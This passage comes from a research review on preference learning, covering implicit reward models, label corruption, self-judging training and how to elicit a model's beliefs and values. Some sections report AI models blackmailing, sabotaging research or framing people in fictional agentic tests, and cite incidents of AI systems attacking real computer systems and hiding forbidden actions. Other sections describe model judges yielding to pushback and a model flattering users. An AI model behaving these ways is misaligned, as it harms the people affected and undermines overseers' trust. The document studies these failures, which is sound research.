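They also trained three models, the largest of them Llama 2 7B, on pairs from a dataset of human preferences and tracked how the models ranked each pair during training. When a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters did best on held-out data, it had corrected fewer than 10 percent of the pairs it initially ranked wrongly. Most of the improvement in the loss came from widening the margin on pairs already in the right order.

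The loss can fall a long way before a ranking changes. In the example above, with β at 0.1, the loss has fallen from 0.693 to 0.595, but it would have to fall below 0.489 before the better answer became the more likely one. The two apology emails are a more extreme case. The longer Draft B won 70 percent of comparisons but started out 10¹⁸ times less likely than Draft A. Even perfect training on those comparisons would reduce this disadvantage only by a factor of about 4,800, so the ranking would still count as wrong.

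Dividing by the reference probability, like the correction Rodriguez and colleagues proposed, removes much of the effect of length and familiar wording. But the division also removes what the model learned before preference training. If the reference model already strongly favored a correct answer and training did not change that answer's probability, its implicit reward would be zero. The implicit reward therefore shows what training changed, but it is a poor measure of which answers the model treats as correct.

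Raising a model's ranking accuracy doesn't always make it write better answers. Early in training, ranking accuracy rose together with the win rate, which is how often GPT-4 preferred the model's new answers to those of a baseline. As the model moved further from its starting point, ranking accuracy kept rising while the win rate fell. The percentages are dated because they come from small models trained on fixed sets of answers, but the algebra still applies to any model trained with this objective.

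### Reading rewards from the generator or from a separate layer

Developers can also use the implicit reward to grade new answers, in place of an explicit reward model with its own output layer. Both kinds of reward model can share the same starting model, labels and loss, but researchers had found that implicit ones tend to rank unseen answers less accurately. One suggested explanation was that an implicit reward model has to learn to write good answers as well as recognize them. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) found evidence against this explanation in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*

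One experiment used a puzzle in which the solver must find a route through a network that visits every point once and returns to the start. Such routes are easy to check but hard to find. An implicit and an explicit reward model both learned from pairs with one valid and one invalid route. On new networks, the implicit reward model picked the valid route 99.3 percent of the time and the explicit one 98.0 percent, but the generator behind the implicit reward model never produced a valid route.

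The formula for the implicit reward shows how this is possible. Favoring valid routes by a margin of δ requires raising their probability by a factor of at most exp(δ/β). If the margin equals β and the probabilities of the invalid routes don't change, raising a valid route's probability from one in a billion to 2.7 in a billion is enough. The model then recognizes the route almost perfectly but will almost never write it.

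Razin and colleagues attribute the weakness of implicit reward models to their reliance on particular words. In one experiment, reward models learned to prefer four handwritten replies that agreed with a statement over four that disagreed. The explicit and implicit models both ranked the original replies perfectly. When the replies were reworded but kept their meaning, the explicit models still scored 100 percent, while the implicit ones scored about 2 percent, far below the 50 percent expected from guessing. The implicit models therefore almost always preferred the reworded replies that disagreed.

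This happens because the probabilities of all possible next tokens sum to one. If training makes a reply more likely to open with "Yes", other openings must become less likely overall, and "Absolutely" may lose the most because it fits the same place. The implicit reward of "Absolutely, I agree" can then fall even though training rewarded agreement. An explicit reward model doesn't have this problem, because it scores an internal representation of the whole reply, and replies with similar meanings tend to have similar representations.

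The differences were smaller on real data. The table shows the average accuracy of reward models built from six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters.

| Trained on | Tested on | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | New chat answers | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| General chat | Paraphrased or translated chat answers | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| General chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
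| Mathematics | New answers from the same dataset | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Mathematics | Another mathematics dataset | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

Implicit reward models did better than explicit ones when trained on chat and tested on mathematics and code, so neither kind is always preferable. Razin and colleagues don't fully explain this result. They also tested reward models in which the language model is asked whether an answer is good and the probability of "Yes" is the reward. Their main conclusions about explicit reward models held for these too. A reward based on validating an answer is thus less sensitive to wording than one based on generating it, even when both come from the same model and the same labels.

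### Annotators who miss a swapped choice

All these methods assume that the labels express preferences. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested whether annotators would notice if someone replaced their choice. Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of chatbot replies. After some choices, a new page showed one reply, described it as the one they had selected, and asked them to justify their choice. For four of the 20 pairs, the page showed the reply they had rejected.

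Participants did not object to 91 percent of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 people missed all four of theirs. One participant chose a reply explaining that Lucifer's title "morning star" comes from the planet Venus. The page then showed the other reply, which says that Lucifer is a planet, and the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

The written justifications give a more mixed picture than the headline figure.

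| Justification | Number of swaps | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Says that this was not the chosen reply | 18 | 9.0% |
| Describes the reply originally chosen | 69 | 34.5% |
| Describes the substituted reply | 42 | 21.0% |
| Too vague to match either | 71 | 35.5% |

Only about a fifth of the justifications clearly defended the substituted reply. In more than a third, people described the reply they had originally chosen, so they remembered something of it even though they didn't report a swap. Some may have noticed the swap and not bothered to report it. Language models did most of the classification, which is a modest weakness for detecting explicit objections and a larger one for deciding which reply a vague sentence describes.

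The swap came after each participant had made a choice, so it didn't corrupt any label. Participants who missed the swap didn't necessarily choose arbitrarily. Someone can have a good reason to prefer one of two unfamiliar texts and forget a minute later which one it was, especially when the page shows only one of them. Presenting the same pairs again in the same form after a delay, which Wu proposes for future work, would better test whether the labels are stable. The participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56 percent of the time, but disagreement between people can also come from differences in taste.

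Wu then tried a similar manipulation on fifteen model judges from eight providers, including Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o-mini. Each judge compared 200 pairs and gave its reasons. In the next message, Wu calmly told the judge it had made the opposite choice and asked it to elaborate. Nine judges accepted the false claim in at most 1.5 percent of cases, while the other six accepted it in 4 to 33 percent.

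Unlike the people, the models had their earlier replies in front of them. When the first reply contained only a label and no reasons, DeepSeek-R1 accepted 51.7 percent of false attributions, up from 1.5 percent. Three other models also became significantly worse at detecting them, but six still caught nearly every one. The models therefore don't all need their earlier reasons to detect a swap.

Open disagreement had a much stronger effect. When the message correctly named the judge's choice but said the other reply was much better and the judge should reconsider, the median model switched 91 percent of the time. This matters more for feedback collected over several turns than for ordinary AI feedback, where the judge gives its verdict in a single call.

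### Random swaps and systematic reversals

In the third experiment, Wu corrupted the training labels but not the test labels. Wu trained two reward models, one with 86 million parameters and the other with 2 billion, on about 160,000 pairs of chatbot replies after swapping the preferred and rejected replies in a random share of the pairs.

Wu measured signal strength by the reward margin, the average reward of preferred replies minus that of rejected ones. The margin fell by half when Wu swapped 16.3 percent of the labels for the smaller model and 32.6 percent for the larger one. Accuracy in picking the preferred reply hardly changed at first, falling by 0.9 percentage points with 10 percent of labels swapped, 2.5 points with 20 percent and 4.5 points with 30 percent. With 50 percent swapped, it fell by 17.4 points, to the level of guessing.

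Wu concludes that standard accuracy checks can miss serious corruption. But random swaps should have almost exactly this effect. If a share p of the original labels favors A and a random share s of all labels gets swapped, the new share p′ satisfies

p′ − 1/2 = (1 − 2s)(p − 1/2)

As long as s is below one half, p′ stays on the same side of one half as p. With enough labels, the reward model would rank every pair as before, but with smaller reward gaps. For a pair on which 80 percent of labels favor A, the gap falls from 1.39 to 1.05 when 10 percent of labels are swapped, and to 0.49 when 30 percent are. The gap halves at 22 percent, which lies between Wu's two estimates.

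A smaller gap correctly reflects less reliable labels and isn't harmful in itself. If every reward shrank by half, halving β would produce the same generator. The harm comes from random errors, which change some rankings because the number of labels is limited. With 10 percent of labels swapped, the smaller reward model ranked 11 percent of test pairs differently from the one trained on clean labels. Accuracy fell by only 0.9 points, so about 6 percent of pairs must have gone from right to wrong and about 5 percent from wrong to right.

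Wu also used each reward model to pick the best of up to 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, then graded the picks with a reward model trained on clean labels. The benefit of picking shrank as corruption increased and vanished at 50 percent, where the labels contain no information. The scores that the corrupted reward models gave their picks still rose with the number of answers. Wu calls this an illusion of optimization, but it would happen with any scoring rule, even a random one, because the highest of 64 numbers tends to be larger than the highest of 8.

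Unlike random swapping, a systematic reversal between modes can move the share of labels favoring A across one half. In the pooled example, that share is 57.5 percent. Randomly swapping 37.5 percent of the choices would produce the same share, so no one could tell the two causes apart from the counts for that pair. Collecting more labels will eventually establish that A is the preferred answer if the disagreement is random, but will only give a more precise estimate of the mixture if the disagreement comes from two modes.

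Accuracy on held-out labels doesn't protect against this either. Wu could measure the damage because the test labels were clean. A developer who trains and tests on labels from the same mode has no such clean labels to test against. A reward model that learns the order implied by prices will score well on a test made of prices, even if choices would give the opposite order.

Wu again swapped 30 percent of labels, but this time chose either the pairs with the widest reward margins or those with the narrowest. Swapping the narrow-margin pairs did more damage than random swapping and nearly destroyed the signal, while swapping the wide-margin pairs left most of it intact. Generating and judging probably conflict most often when two answers are close, so the narrow-margin swaps resemble real reversals more than random ones do, but they still ignore the content of the answers. If one mode consistently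 favored longer or more confident answers, the reward model could learn that tendency and apply it to every new prompt.

A similar systematic error has already occurred. Wu mentions a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a dataset whose preference pairs are built from separate ratings. Correcting the ratings changed the preferred answer in nearly half the examples, and people found the bug only by inspecting the data months after its release.

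### Training on a model's own verdicts

AI feedback can include a model's judgments of its own answers. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model criticizes and rewrites its answers according to written principles, then trains on the rewritten versions. A language model then compares pairs of answers according to the principles, and a reward model trained on these comparisons is used for reinforcement learning. Self-rewarding training, a method from 2024, uses one model as both generator and judge. The model writes several answers to a prompt and scores each one. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers become a pair for direct preference optimization, and the improved model writes and scores the answers for the next round.

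Constitutional AI relies on comparing answers, while self-rewarding training relies on scoring them. Because ratings and rankings can favor different answers, the two methods could push the same generator in different directions, even if it started with the same principles.

Song, Zhang and colleagues studied when training on one's own verdicts can work, in a 2024 paper called *Mind the Gap*, which is unrelated to the study of values and dilemmas with the same title. They define the generation-verification gap as

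accuracy of the answers after filtering by the verdicts − accuracy of all the answers

The generation-verification gap is different from the generator-validator gap, which measures how often a model disagrees with itself. Suppose that 60 of a model's 100 answers are right, and it accepts 48 of those and 12 of the 40 wrong ones. Then 80 percent of the accepted answers are right, compared with 60 percent of all its answers, so the generation-verification gap is 20 percentage points. If the model accepted half of the right answers and half of the wrong ones, the gap would be zero, even though it would reject 50 of its own answers. Disagreeing with itself helps a model improve only if it rejects a larger share of its wrong answers than of its right ones.

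The experiments used Qwen, Llama and Yi models that had not been post-trained. Each model wrote 128 answers to every mathematics problem and judged each answer once. Small models such as Qwen-2 0.5B and Llama 2 7B had a gap of zero or less with nearly every way of judging, so training on their own judgments would not have helped them. When the models reasoned before giving a score, the gap as a share of the remaining room for improvement grew steadily with pretraining compute.

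Whether a model could gain from its own judgments sometimes depended on how they were elicited. Song and colleagues compared scores given after written reasoning with verdicts based on the probability the model gave to the label "Correct". For medium and large models, judging with written reasoning always produced a positive gap, but the label method sometimes produced none, even for models as large as Qwen-1.5 32B. A developer who tried only the label method could have concluded that the model was unable to improve itself. The two methods differ in the amount of reasoning as well as the form of the answer, so the benefit may come mainly from the reasoning. Different ways of judging also caught different mistakes, and combining them worked better.

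The gap widened with a better judge and narrowed with a better generator, which made fewer mistakes for the judge to catch. When a model was trained repeatedly on its own verdicts, the gap fell to about zero within a few rounds, regardless of model size, and the model's answers became less varied. The gap can close because the remaining answers are right or because the judge can no longer recognize the wrong ones. In the earlier experiment on consistency training, agreement kept rising after accuracy had stopped improving, so closer agreement alone does not show which has happened.

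### From advice to conduct

If a model can judge one way and act another, training its judgments might not change its conduct. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, found a case where it did. They tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 on fictional dilemmas in which it acts as an agent and could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. On average, it misbehaved in 22 percent of runs.

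Researchers first trained the model on similar dilemmas in which it behaved well, then on conversations in which it only advised a user facing a dilemma. The users had reasonable goals but could achieve them by breaking norms or evading oversight.

| Training data | Amount | Misbehavior afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, ordinary good responses | 30 million tokens | 15% |
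| Similar dilemmas, responses that discuss ethics and values | 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to users | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

Training on the advice reduced misbehavior as much as training on the largest set of dilemmas similar to the test, with about one twenty-eighth of the data. The model trained on advice also misbehaved less on a broader automated assessment than the models trained on the dilemmas. Training on dilemmas like those in the test improved the test score more than it improved behavior in other situations.

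The improvement depended on the quality of the advice. Claude drafted each piece of advice in the training data and then rewrote it to fit the relevant part of Anthropic's constitution, a document on how Claude should act and why. When Kutasov and colleagues left out the rewriting, misbehavior after training was 19 percent, close to the 22 percent without any training. They suspect that explaining why an action is right teaches more than showing the action alone. The results for the similar dilemmas support this, because responses that discussed ethics and values also worked much better there than ordinary good behavior.

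The experiment didn't include training on bare verdicts, such as "yes" or "no" to whether a user should do something, so it can't show whether training on ordinary preference labels would carry over to conduct in the same way. Discouragingly, when Kutasov and colleagues selected training examples with the reward model that Anthropic used for human feedback, this worked even worse than selecting them with a language model that checked for misbehavior. They believe the reward model was poor at recognizing good behavior in an agent. At that time, nearly all of Anthropic's training for harmless behavior consisted of ordinary chats in which the model had no tools.

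Training on documents about the constitution and on stories of AI systems behaving well also helped, reducing the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent in one experiment. But the trained models answered "What does Claude think?" and "What do you think?" somewhat differently, and the difference persisted even in Claude Opus 4.5. So a model can learn what its developer wants it to value without reporting those values as its own.

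The documents a model is trained on before preference training can also change what it learns from the same examples. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about a specification of how they should behave, and then on examples of good behavior. Two models trained on identical examples could apply different values in new situations if the earlier documents described different specifications.

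In Anthropic's *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) is less optimistic about such training, warning that alignment training often generalizes poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. Although Anthropic had used the methods from *Teaching Claude Why* in every production model since Opus 4.5, Lindsey lists recent incidents in which Claude and other AI systems attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions.

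The two accounts are compatible. Kutasov and colleagues showed that training on advice can change a model's behavior in three kinds of fictional dilemma and on a broader but limited assessment. They mostly used older models, and they warn that their tests can't rule out harmful behavior in other situations. Lindsey describes newer models in a much wider range of situations. So far, only tests of behavior can show how far the effect of such training extends.

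## Which answers should count as the model's belief or value

When a model's answers conflict, anyone who wants to know what it believes or prefers has to decide which to rely on. If a model gives one date for a battle when generating and accepts another when judging, we can look up the correct date, and the mode that is usually right on such questions is the better guide to what the model knows. There is no similar way to check whether a model prefers frank advice to flattery.

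### Knowledge that doesn't reach the answer

A model can encode a fact and still never output it. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) tested three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on about 1,700 questions, such as who wrote a certain book or which company made a certain vehicle. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question from each model, added the right answer if it was missing, and scored every answer. They defined the model's knowledge, K, as the share of all possible right-wrong answer pairs in which the right answer scored higher.

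K depends on where the scores come from. Gekhman and colleagues took some scores from generating (the answer's probability, with or without an adjustment for length) and some from validating (the probability of "True" when the prompt asks whether the answer is correct). They took others from a probe, a simple classifier that learns to tell right answers from wrong ones using the numbers the model computes internally as it reads a question and an answer. They trained the probe on other questions, so it could not have learned the tested facts from its training labels.

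The table shows Gemma 2 9B's scores for the question "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The B58 is a Volvo bus, but BMW makes an engine with the same name.

| Answer | Correct? | Generating | Validating | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
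| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| Pairs ranked correctly | | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

Validating scored higher than generating for every model and every kind of fact, and the probe scored higher than validating. On average, K was 40 percent higher with the probe than with the best score based on output probabilities. The difference ranged from 14 percent for Llama to 57 percent for Gemma. Gekhman and colleagues call this difference "hidden knowledge". For about 9 percent of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

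Some apparently hidden knowledge is easy to find without a probe. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked a very small Qwen model whether each of 1,200 conclusions followed from its premises. Half of them did, but the model answered "YES" every time. A probe could rank a valid conclusion above an invalid one 96 percent of the time. The model also tended to give "YES" a bigger lead over "NO" when the conclusion was valid, and the size of that lead ranked them correctly 89 percent of the time. Because the model was biased toward "YES", moving the cutoff between the two answers raised its accuracy from 50 to 81 percent. In a larger Qwen model, the probe ranked conclusions barely better than the lead did.

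A misplaced cutoff can't explain the result of *Inside-Out*, because adding the same amount to every score leaves the ranking unchanged. A more serious concern is Villuri and colleagues' finding that, when models wrote their own answers, ten features of the visible text predicted which answers were correct at least as well as the probes did. A probe can therefore seem to detect a model's knowledge when it has only learned what correct answers tend to look like. This is less likely when every candidate is the name of a company, but comparing the probe with a classifier that uses only the text would test this.

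Newer and much larger models also hold facts that they fail to state. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as encoded if a model could supply it after reading the passage that leads up to it, and as known only if the model could answer four questions about it, two in each direction. For example, a model might correctly say where Oasis played their first gig but fail the reversed question, which asks which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had encoded 95 to 98 percent of the facts but could not recall 25 to 33 percent without reasoning first. In multiple-choice form, the reversed questions were no harder than the direct ones.

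Part of that gap comes from the definitions. A fact counts as encoded if the model succeeds at one of two tasks, but it counts as known only if the model answers all four questions correctly. A model with an independent 90 percent chance of passing each question would pass all four only 66 percent of the time. But the definitions can't explain why reasoning recovered 40 to 65 percent of the facts that the models had encoded but couldn't state directly. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) reports that reasoning helped as much on simple questions as on questions that take several steps, so the models weren't mainly deducing the answers from other facts.

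Failing to generate a fact is weak evidence that a model lacks it, while recognizing the fact among plausible wrong options is better evidence that the model has it. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) uses a test that falls between recall and recognition. The model is given only the first token of the right answer and must produce the rest, and the result is compared with the result after an equally likely wrong start.

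### When probabilities beat questions

For grammar, the probability a model gives a text can be a better guide than the model's judgment of it. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (Hu and Levy, 2023) compared the two in six models that are now old. The direct method checked whether a model gave "Every child has studied" a higher probability than "Every child have studied". The prompting method asked the model whether a sentence was good English, or which of two sentences was better. The direct method usually did as well or better, and the two methods agreed less as the questions became less like ordinary text prediction.

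Hu and Levy suggest that a model's probabilities might represent its competence, while its answers to questions might represent its performance. Linguists use these terms to separate what speakers know about their language from what they manage to say on a given occasion. Hu and Levy also report an objection from the linguist Roni Katzir, who argues that a model's mistakes reflect its competence because extra time and resources would not fix them. That argument looks weaker now that extra reasoning recovers so many facts. *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (2024) supports the distinction for small models, which can fail a question about a sentence because of the demands of the question itself.

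The results on grammar and on facts can be reconciled because they compare different kinds of candidates. The two sentences about the child have the same length and differ in one word, so most of the irrelevant influences on their probabilities cancel out. "Volvo Buses" and "BMW" differ in length and familiarity as well as in truth. The probabilities a model assigns when generating are therefore a good measure of belief when the candidates are nearly identical and a poor one otherwise, unless researchers first correct them for frequency.

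### Four criteria for belief

Getting the right answer doesn't by itself show that a model believes it. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose that something inside a model counts as a belief to the degree that it meets four criteria:

- Accuracy: it is mostly right about matters on which the model should be right.
- Coherence: it treats paraphrases alike, and treats a claim and its denial as opposites.
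- Uniformity: it works the same way across subjects, from the locations of cities to the sizes of numbers.
- Use: the model relies on it in deciding what to output.

Accuracy alone doesn't show that a probe detects belief, because other properties coincide with truth in any set of test sentences. Levinstein and Herrmann examined a probe that was over 80 percent accurate on common facts, but its accuracy fell to between 40 and 60 percent when they added sentences containing "not". Coherence alone isn't enough either, because a probe that detected what most Westerners believe could also be coherent. To test whether the model uses a representation, researchers can alter it and check whether the outputs change as they would if the model's belief had changed.

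Herrmann and Levinstein wrote the criteria to apply to representations inside a model because they doubted that behavior alone could reveal stable beliefs. A person who bets on rain probably expects rain, but a language model's bet is weaker evidence of belief because the model can't spend the winnings. The criteria are still helpful for comparing elicitation modes.

The raw probability of generating an answer fails the test of coherence because it depends on how familiar the wording is. When validating, a model can accept both a common term and a rare synonym, and Rodriguez and colleagues treat the validator's probability as the model's belief. But the small Qwen model accepted hundreds of conclusions together with their negations, so validation can also fail the test of coherence. A probe may be accurate and coherent but still fail the test of use, because the model might never use the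 information the probe detects.

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested something close to coherence and use without looking inside the models. They gave each model 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the werewolf in a party game, and predicting the results of social science experiments. For every case, they asked 16 questions, some about probabilities, such as how likely the patient was to have the disease, and others about decisions, such as whether to test the patient. If all 16 answers reflect one belief, an observer should be able to infer it from some of them and predict the rest.

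Smolin and Wilder represent the belief as a number z between 0 and 1 and assume that, for each kind of yes-or-no decision,

log(P / (1 − P)) = a + b × log(z / (1 − z))

where P is the probability that the model acts, b is positive, and a and b are the same for every case. A stronger belief can then only make the action more likely. For the most capable models, the predictions put cases in the right order about 80 to 95 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. A single stated probability carried over 90 percent of the predictive power of all the other answers together in the best models, but much less in weak ones.

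Some of the decisions were equivalent for an agent that maximizes its average payoff. For example, a bet that wins two points if the patient has the disease and loses one point otherwise is worth taking when the probability of disease exceeds one third, and an instruction to treat a missed case as twice as bad as a false alarm leads to the same cutoff. Weaker models often required a higher probability to act when the decision was framed as a bet, but GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest model Smolin and Wilder examined, was much more consistent.

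This is good evidence that capable models have something like beliefs about such questions. It doesn't rule out reversals, because most of the success could come from cases that differ widely. Every mode will probably rank a patient with obvious symptoms above a healthy one, but the modes might still disagree on the order of two patients with nearly equal risks. The method also can't detect a mistake that all modes share, since a consistently wrong model would be just as predictable.

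A model's beliefs also depend on the conversation. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about the same case several times and asked for a probability repeatedly after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the stated probabilities came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) notes that models readily take a description of a situation as a cue to play a role, so it is hard to tell whether new context has changed a model's belief or only prompted it to role-play.

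For factual questions, the most defensible single measure of a capable model's belief is the probability it states after reasoning, averaged over several separate calls. Researchers should still check that number against the model's decisions and, where possible, against the facts.

### Frank and flattering replies

Values have no such check. Suppose someone who wants to open a bakery asks a model what it thinks of the business plan. In a flattering reply, the model calls the plan inspiring and suggests names for the shop. In a frank reply of the same length, it points out that the rent would take 60 percent of the expected sales. Across 100 separate conversations, the model writes a flattering reply 80 times and a frank one 20 times. When it compares one of each, in both orders, it ranks the frank reply higher 90 times out of 100. The pattern persists when the test is repeated, so noise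 doesn't explain it.

The bakery owner receives only what the model writes, which is a good reason to judge the model by its conduct. On this view, the model values flattery. Expressed values can also be misleading. Abels and colleagues gave three models a set of standard tasks for measuring concern for others, and the models' answers put about equal weight on their own payoff and a partner's. In games where the same goals competed, the models' choices implied almost no concern for the partner's payoff. Poor planning can't be the whole explanation, because even in the last round, with no future rounds to plan for, the models earned more for themselves than their earlier answers predicted.

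But conduct includes mistakes, and a model that gets a sum wrong doesn't prefer wrong sums. Judging is also a kind of conduct. If the same model labels training data, its preference for frank replies affects everyone who uses the model trained on those labels. A defender of the view can answer that conduct must always be described for a particular setting, so the model flatters when it advises and favors frankness when it judges. That is accurate, but it doesn't resolve the conflict.

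Someone who keeps checking their phone at dinner may sincerely wish they didn't, and most people would take the wish as the better guide to what that person values. The model's considered judgment might likewise be the better guide to what it values. One practical reason is that the model judges with the whole reply in front of it, including the part about the rent. When it writes, it produces one token at a time, and a cheerful opening makes a cheerful continuation more likely. If considered judgment counts, the model values frankness but often fails to act on it, like the models that broke rules under pressure after judging that they shouldn't.

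A model's judgments may not show its values, because it may have learned which advice people approve of without preferring to give it. Its judgments can also be fragile. Most of Wu's model judges usually changed their judgments when faced with open disagreement. Someone who still wants to treat judgments as the model's values could count only those that persist across different lines of reasoning, both orders of the replies, and some disagreement. The bakery model's ranking might pass this test, but many rankings of nearly equal replies would not.

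### Keeping only the rankings that hold everywhere

In 2009 the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a way to evaluate people's welfare without deciding which of their conflicting choices reveals what they want. They rank x above y only if the person never chooses y when x is available, however the choice is presented. The rule requires no theory of the person's mind. They proved that the resulting rankings never form a cycle.

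Applied strictly, the rule would rank very few of a language model's answers, because random sampling occasionally produces almost anything. A looser version would rank x above y if the model clearly favors x in every mode. This version no longer rules out circular rankings, since a model's comparisons can be circular within a single mode. It also needs the frequency correction for generating, or long replies would almost never rank above short ones.

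The looser rule doesn't rank the frank reply against the flattering one, because the model favors one when writing and the other when comparing. It can still rank both above a reply that insults the bakery owner, which the model never writes and always ranks last. A developer who trained a generator on these rankings could teach it to avoid insults, but not whether to mention the rent.

The missing rankings are a serious drawback, since developers most need guidance where modes conflict. Adding a mode can only remove rankings. If comparing and scoring agree on 80 of 100 pairs, and pricing contradicts them on 10 of those, only 70 remain. With enough modes, including silly ones, there might be almost no rankings left.

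Bernheim and Rangel proposed excluding choices that people made while misunderstanding their options. A developer could likewise exclude the model's answers from either generating or judging if it fails simple checks in that mode, such as whether it prefers a working program to a broken one. Disagreements between the two modes are also useful because they show which pairs need a human decision.

### One hidden preference behind every answer

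Discarding conflicting answers wastes information if all of them are noisy evidence of the same preference. In 2020 Hong Jun Jeon, Smitha Milli and Anca Dragan showed that many kinds of human feedback fit one formula. They treat each piece of feedback as a choice c from a set of options, with probability

P(c) = exp(β r(c)) / Σ exp(β r(c′))

The sum runs over all the options c′. The reward r is the same for every kind of feedback, and β measures how reliably the choices follow it. A comparison is a choice between two answers, and with β equal to 1 the formula becomes the Bradley-Terry model. A demonstration is a choice among everything the person could have done. Switching off a robot is also a choice, because the person could have let it continue. A system that learns from all of these can combine them into one estimate of r, giving more weight to the more reliable kinds.

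The formula works well if modes differ only in how noisy they are, but it can't represent the bakery model. The log odds of choosing the frank reply are log(0.2 / 0.8) = −1.39 in writing and log(0.9 / 0.1) = 2.20 in comparing. With one reward and a positive β, both numbers would need the same sign. The remedy is to let a mode have a bias as well as noise:

log odds of the frank reply = β × (reward of frank − reward of flattering) + bias of the mode

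If β is 1 in both modes, each row of the following table reproduces the model's behavior exactly.

| Assumption | Reward of frank minus flattering | Bias in writing | Bias in comparing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing is unbiased | 2.2 | −3.6 | 0 |
| Writing is unbiased | −1.4 | 0 | 3.6 |
| The biases are equal and opposite | 0.4 | −1.8 | 1.8 |

In the first row, the model prefers frankness but habitually flatters, while in the second it prefers flattery but habitually praises frankness. Collecting more answers of the same two kinds would make the percentages more precise but wouldn't help determine which row is correct.

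Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved a much more general version of this in 2018. They describe an agent as a reward combined with a planner, which is whatever turns the reward into behavior, including any mistakes. For any behavior and any reward, some planner produces that behavior from that reward. An agent could be perfectly rational and want exactly what it does, want the opposite and always choose the worst option, or want nothing and act by fixed rules. The behavior is the same in every situation under all three accounts, so observing more of it can't show which one is right.

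Armstrong and Mindermann showed that preferring the simplest account doesn't work either, because such extreme accounts are about as simple as any account of the behavior can be. Separating preferences from errors therefore requires an assumption about which behavior counts as an error.

Researchers often assume that some of a model's answers are errors rather than expressions of its values, and they often have good reason. For example, they count position bias as an error because hardly anyone thinks that a judge values an answer for appearing on the left. Flattery is harder to classify. Training may have taught the model to flatter when it writes, but it may also have taught the model to rank frank replies higher when it judges. Looking inside the network could show how the flattery arises, for instance through a late adjustment to the reply's tone, but researchers would still have to decide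 whether that adjustment is a mistake or a preference for pleasing people.

Abels and colleagues used reasonable assumptions to estimate language models' values from their choices. They gave models written personas with different priorities and had them play three games that involved money, a partner and the environment. Their statistical model estimates both how much a language model values each kind of outcome and several ways its choices can depart from those values, such as looking only one round ahead, repeating the previous action or choosing at random.

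Estimating the models' values and errors together predicted new choices better than assuming that the models perfectly followed their instructed priorities. It also did better than fixing those priorities and estimating only the errors, so the models seem to have acted on somewhat different priorities. Estimates from one game usually predicted choices in another at least as accurately as assuming ideal play under the instructed priorities, so the estimates at least partly carry over between situations.

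Better predictions favor one account over others that predict different behavior. They don't refute Armstrong and Mindermann's impossibility result, because the accounts it concerns all predict the same behavior. Abels and colleagues acknowledge that estimating preferences and decision-making jointly doesn't separate them uniquely. For example, a model that contributes little to a shared fund may give little weight to its partner's interests, or it may fail to account for the benefits in later rounds. Varying the number of rounds can help distinguish these explanations, but only if researchers specify in advance what form the errors can take.

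### No ranking to find

All these approaches assume that the model already has a preference to find. Slovic's work on constructed preference in people suggests that it may not. When the model writes to a hopeful bakery owner, it focuses on encouragement, but when it compares two replies, it easily notices that one leaves out the rent. The model weighs kindness and candor differently when generating and when judging, and it may have no separate preference between them that would show which mode is distorted.

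Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) that preferences are a poor foundation for alignment because people construct them from deeper values and reasons, which a single ranking can't fully express. They would instead align an AI system with standards that suit its role and that the people affected agree on. For example, an adviser on business plans should mention a ruinous rent, and under such a standard that would be reason enough to train the model to reply frankly, whichever reply it prefers.

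If models built every preference from scratch, it would be hard to explain why estimates from one game predict choices in another, or why one number can predict answers to 16 different questions. Part of the explanation may be that a stable process can produce stable results without a stored ranking, just as a cook with the same ingredients and habits will make similar soups without a recipe. On this view, modes should agree when one option is much better and conflict when the options are close or have different strengths. The experiments on gambles and written answers mostly fit that pattern, but a hidden preference with noise and a bias in each mode would also produce it.

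The position also shifts the disagreement to what the adviser should do. Bakery owners, their lenders and the company that sells the model may want different things from it, and negotiating a standard among them could be harder than measuring a preference. But they would be arguing openly, whereas a developer who quietly picks an elicitation mode settles the same question without asking them.

### Three purposes

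Which answers should count depends on why someone is asking. Researchers may want to predict what a model will do, use it to label data for human goals, or learn what the model itself values.

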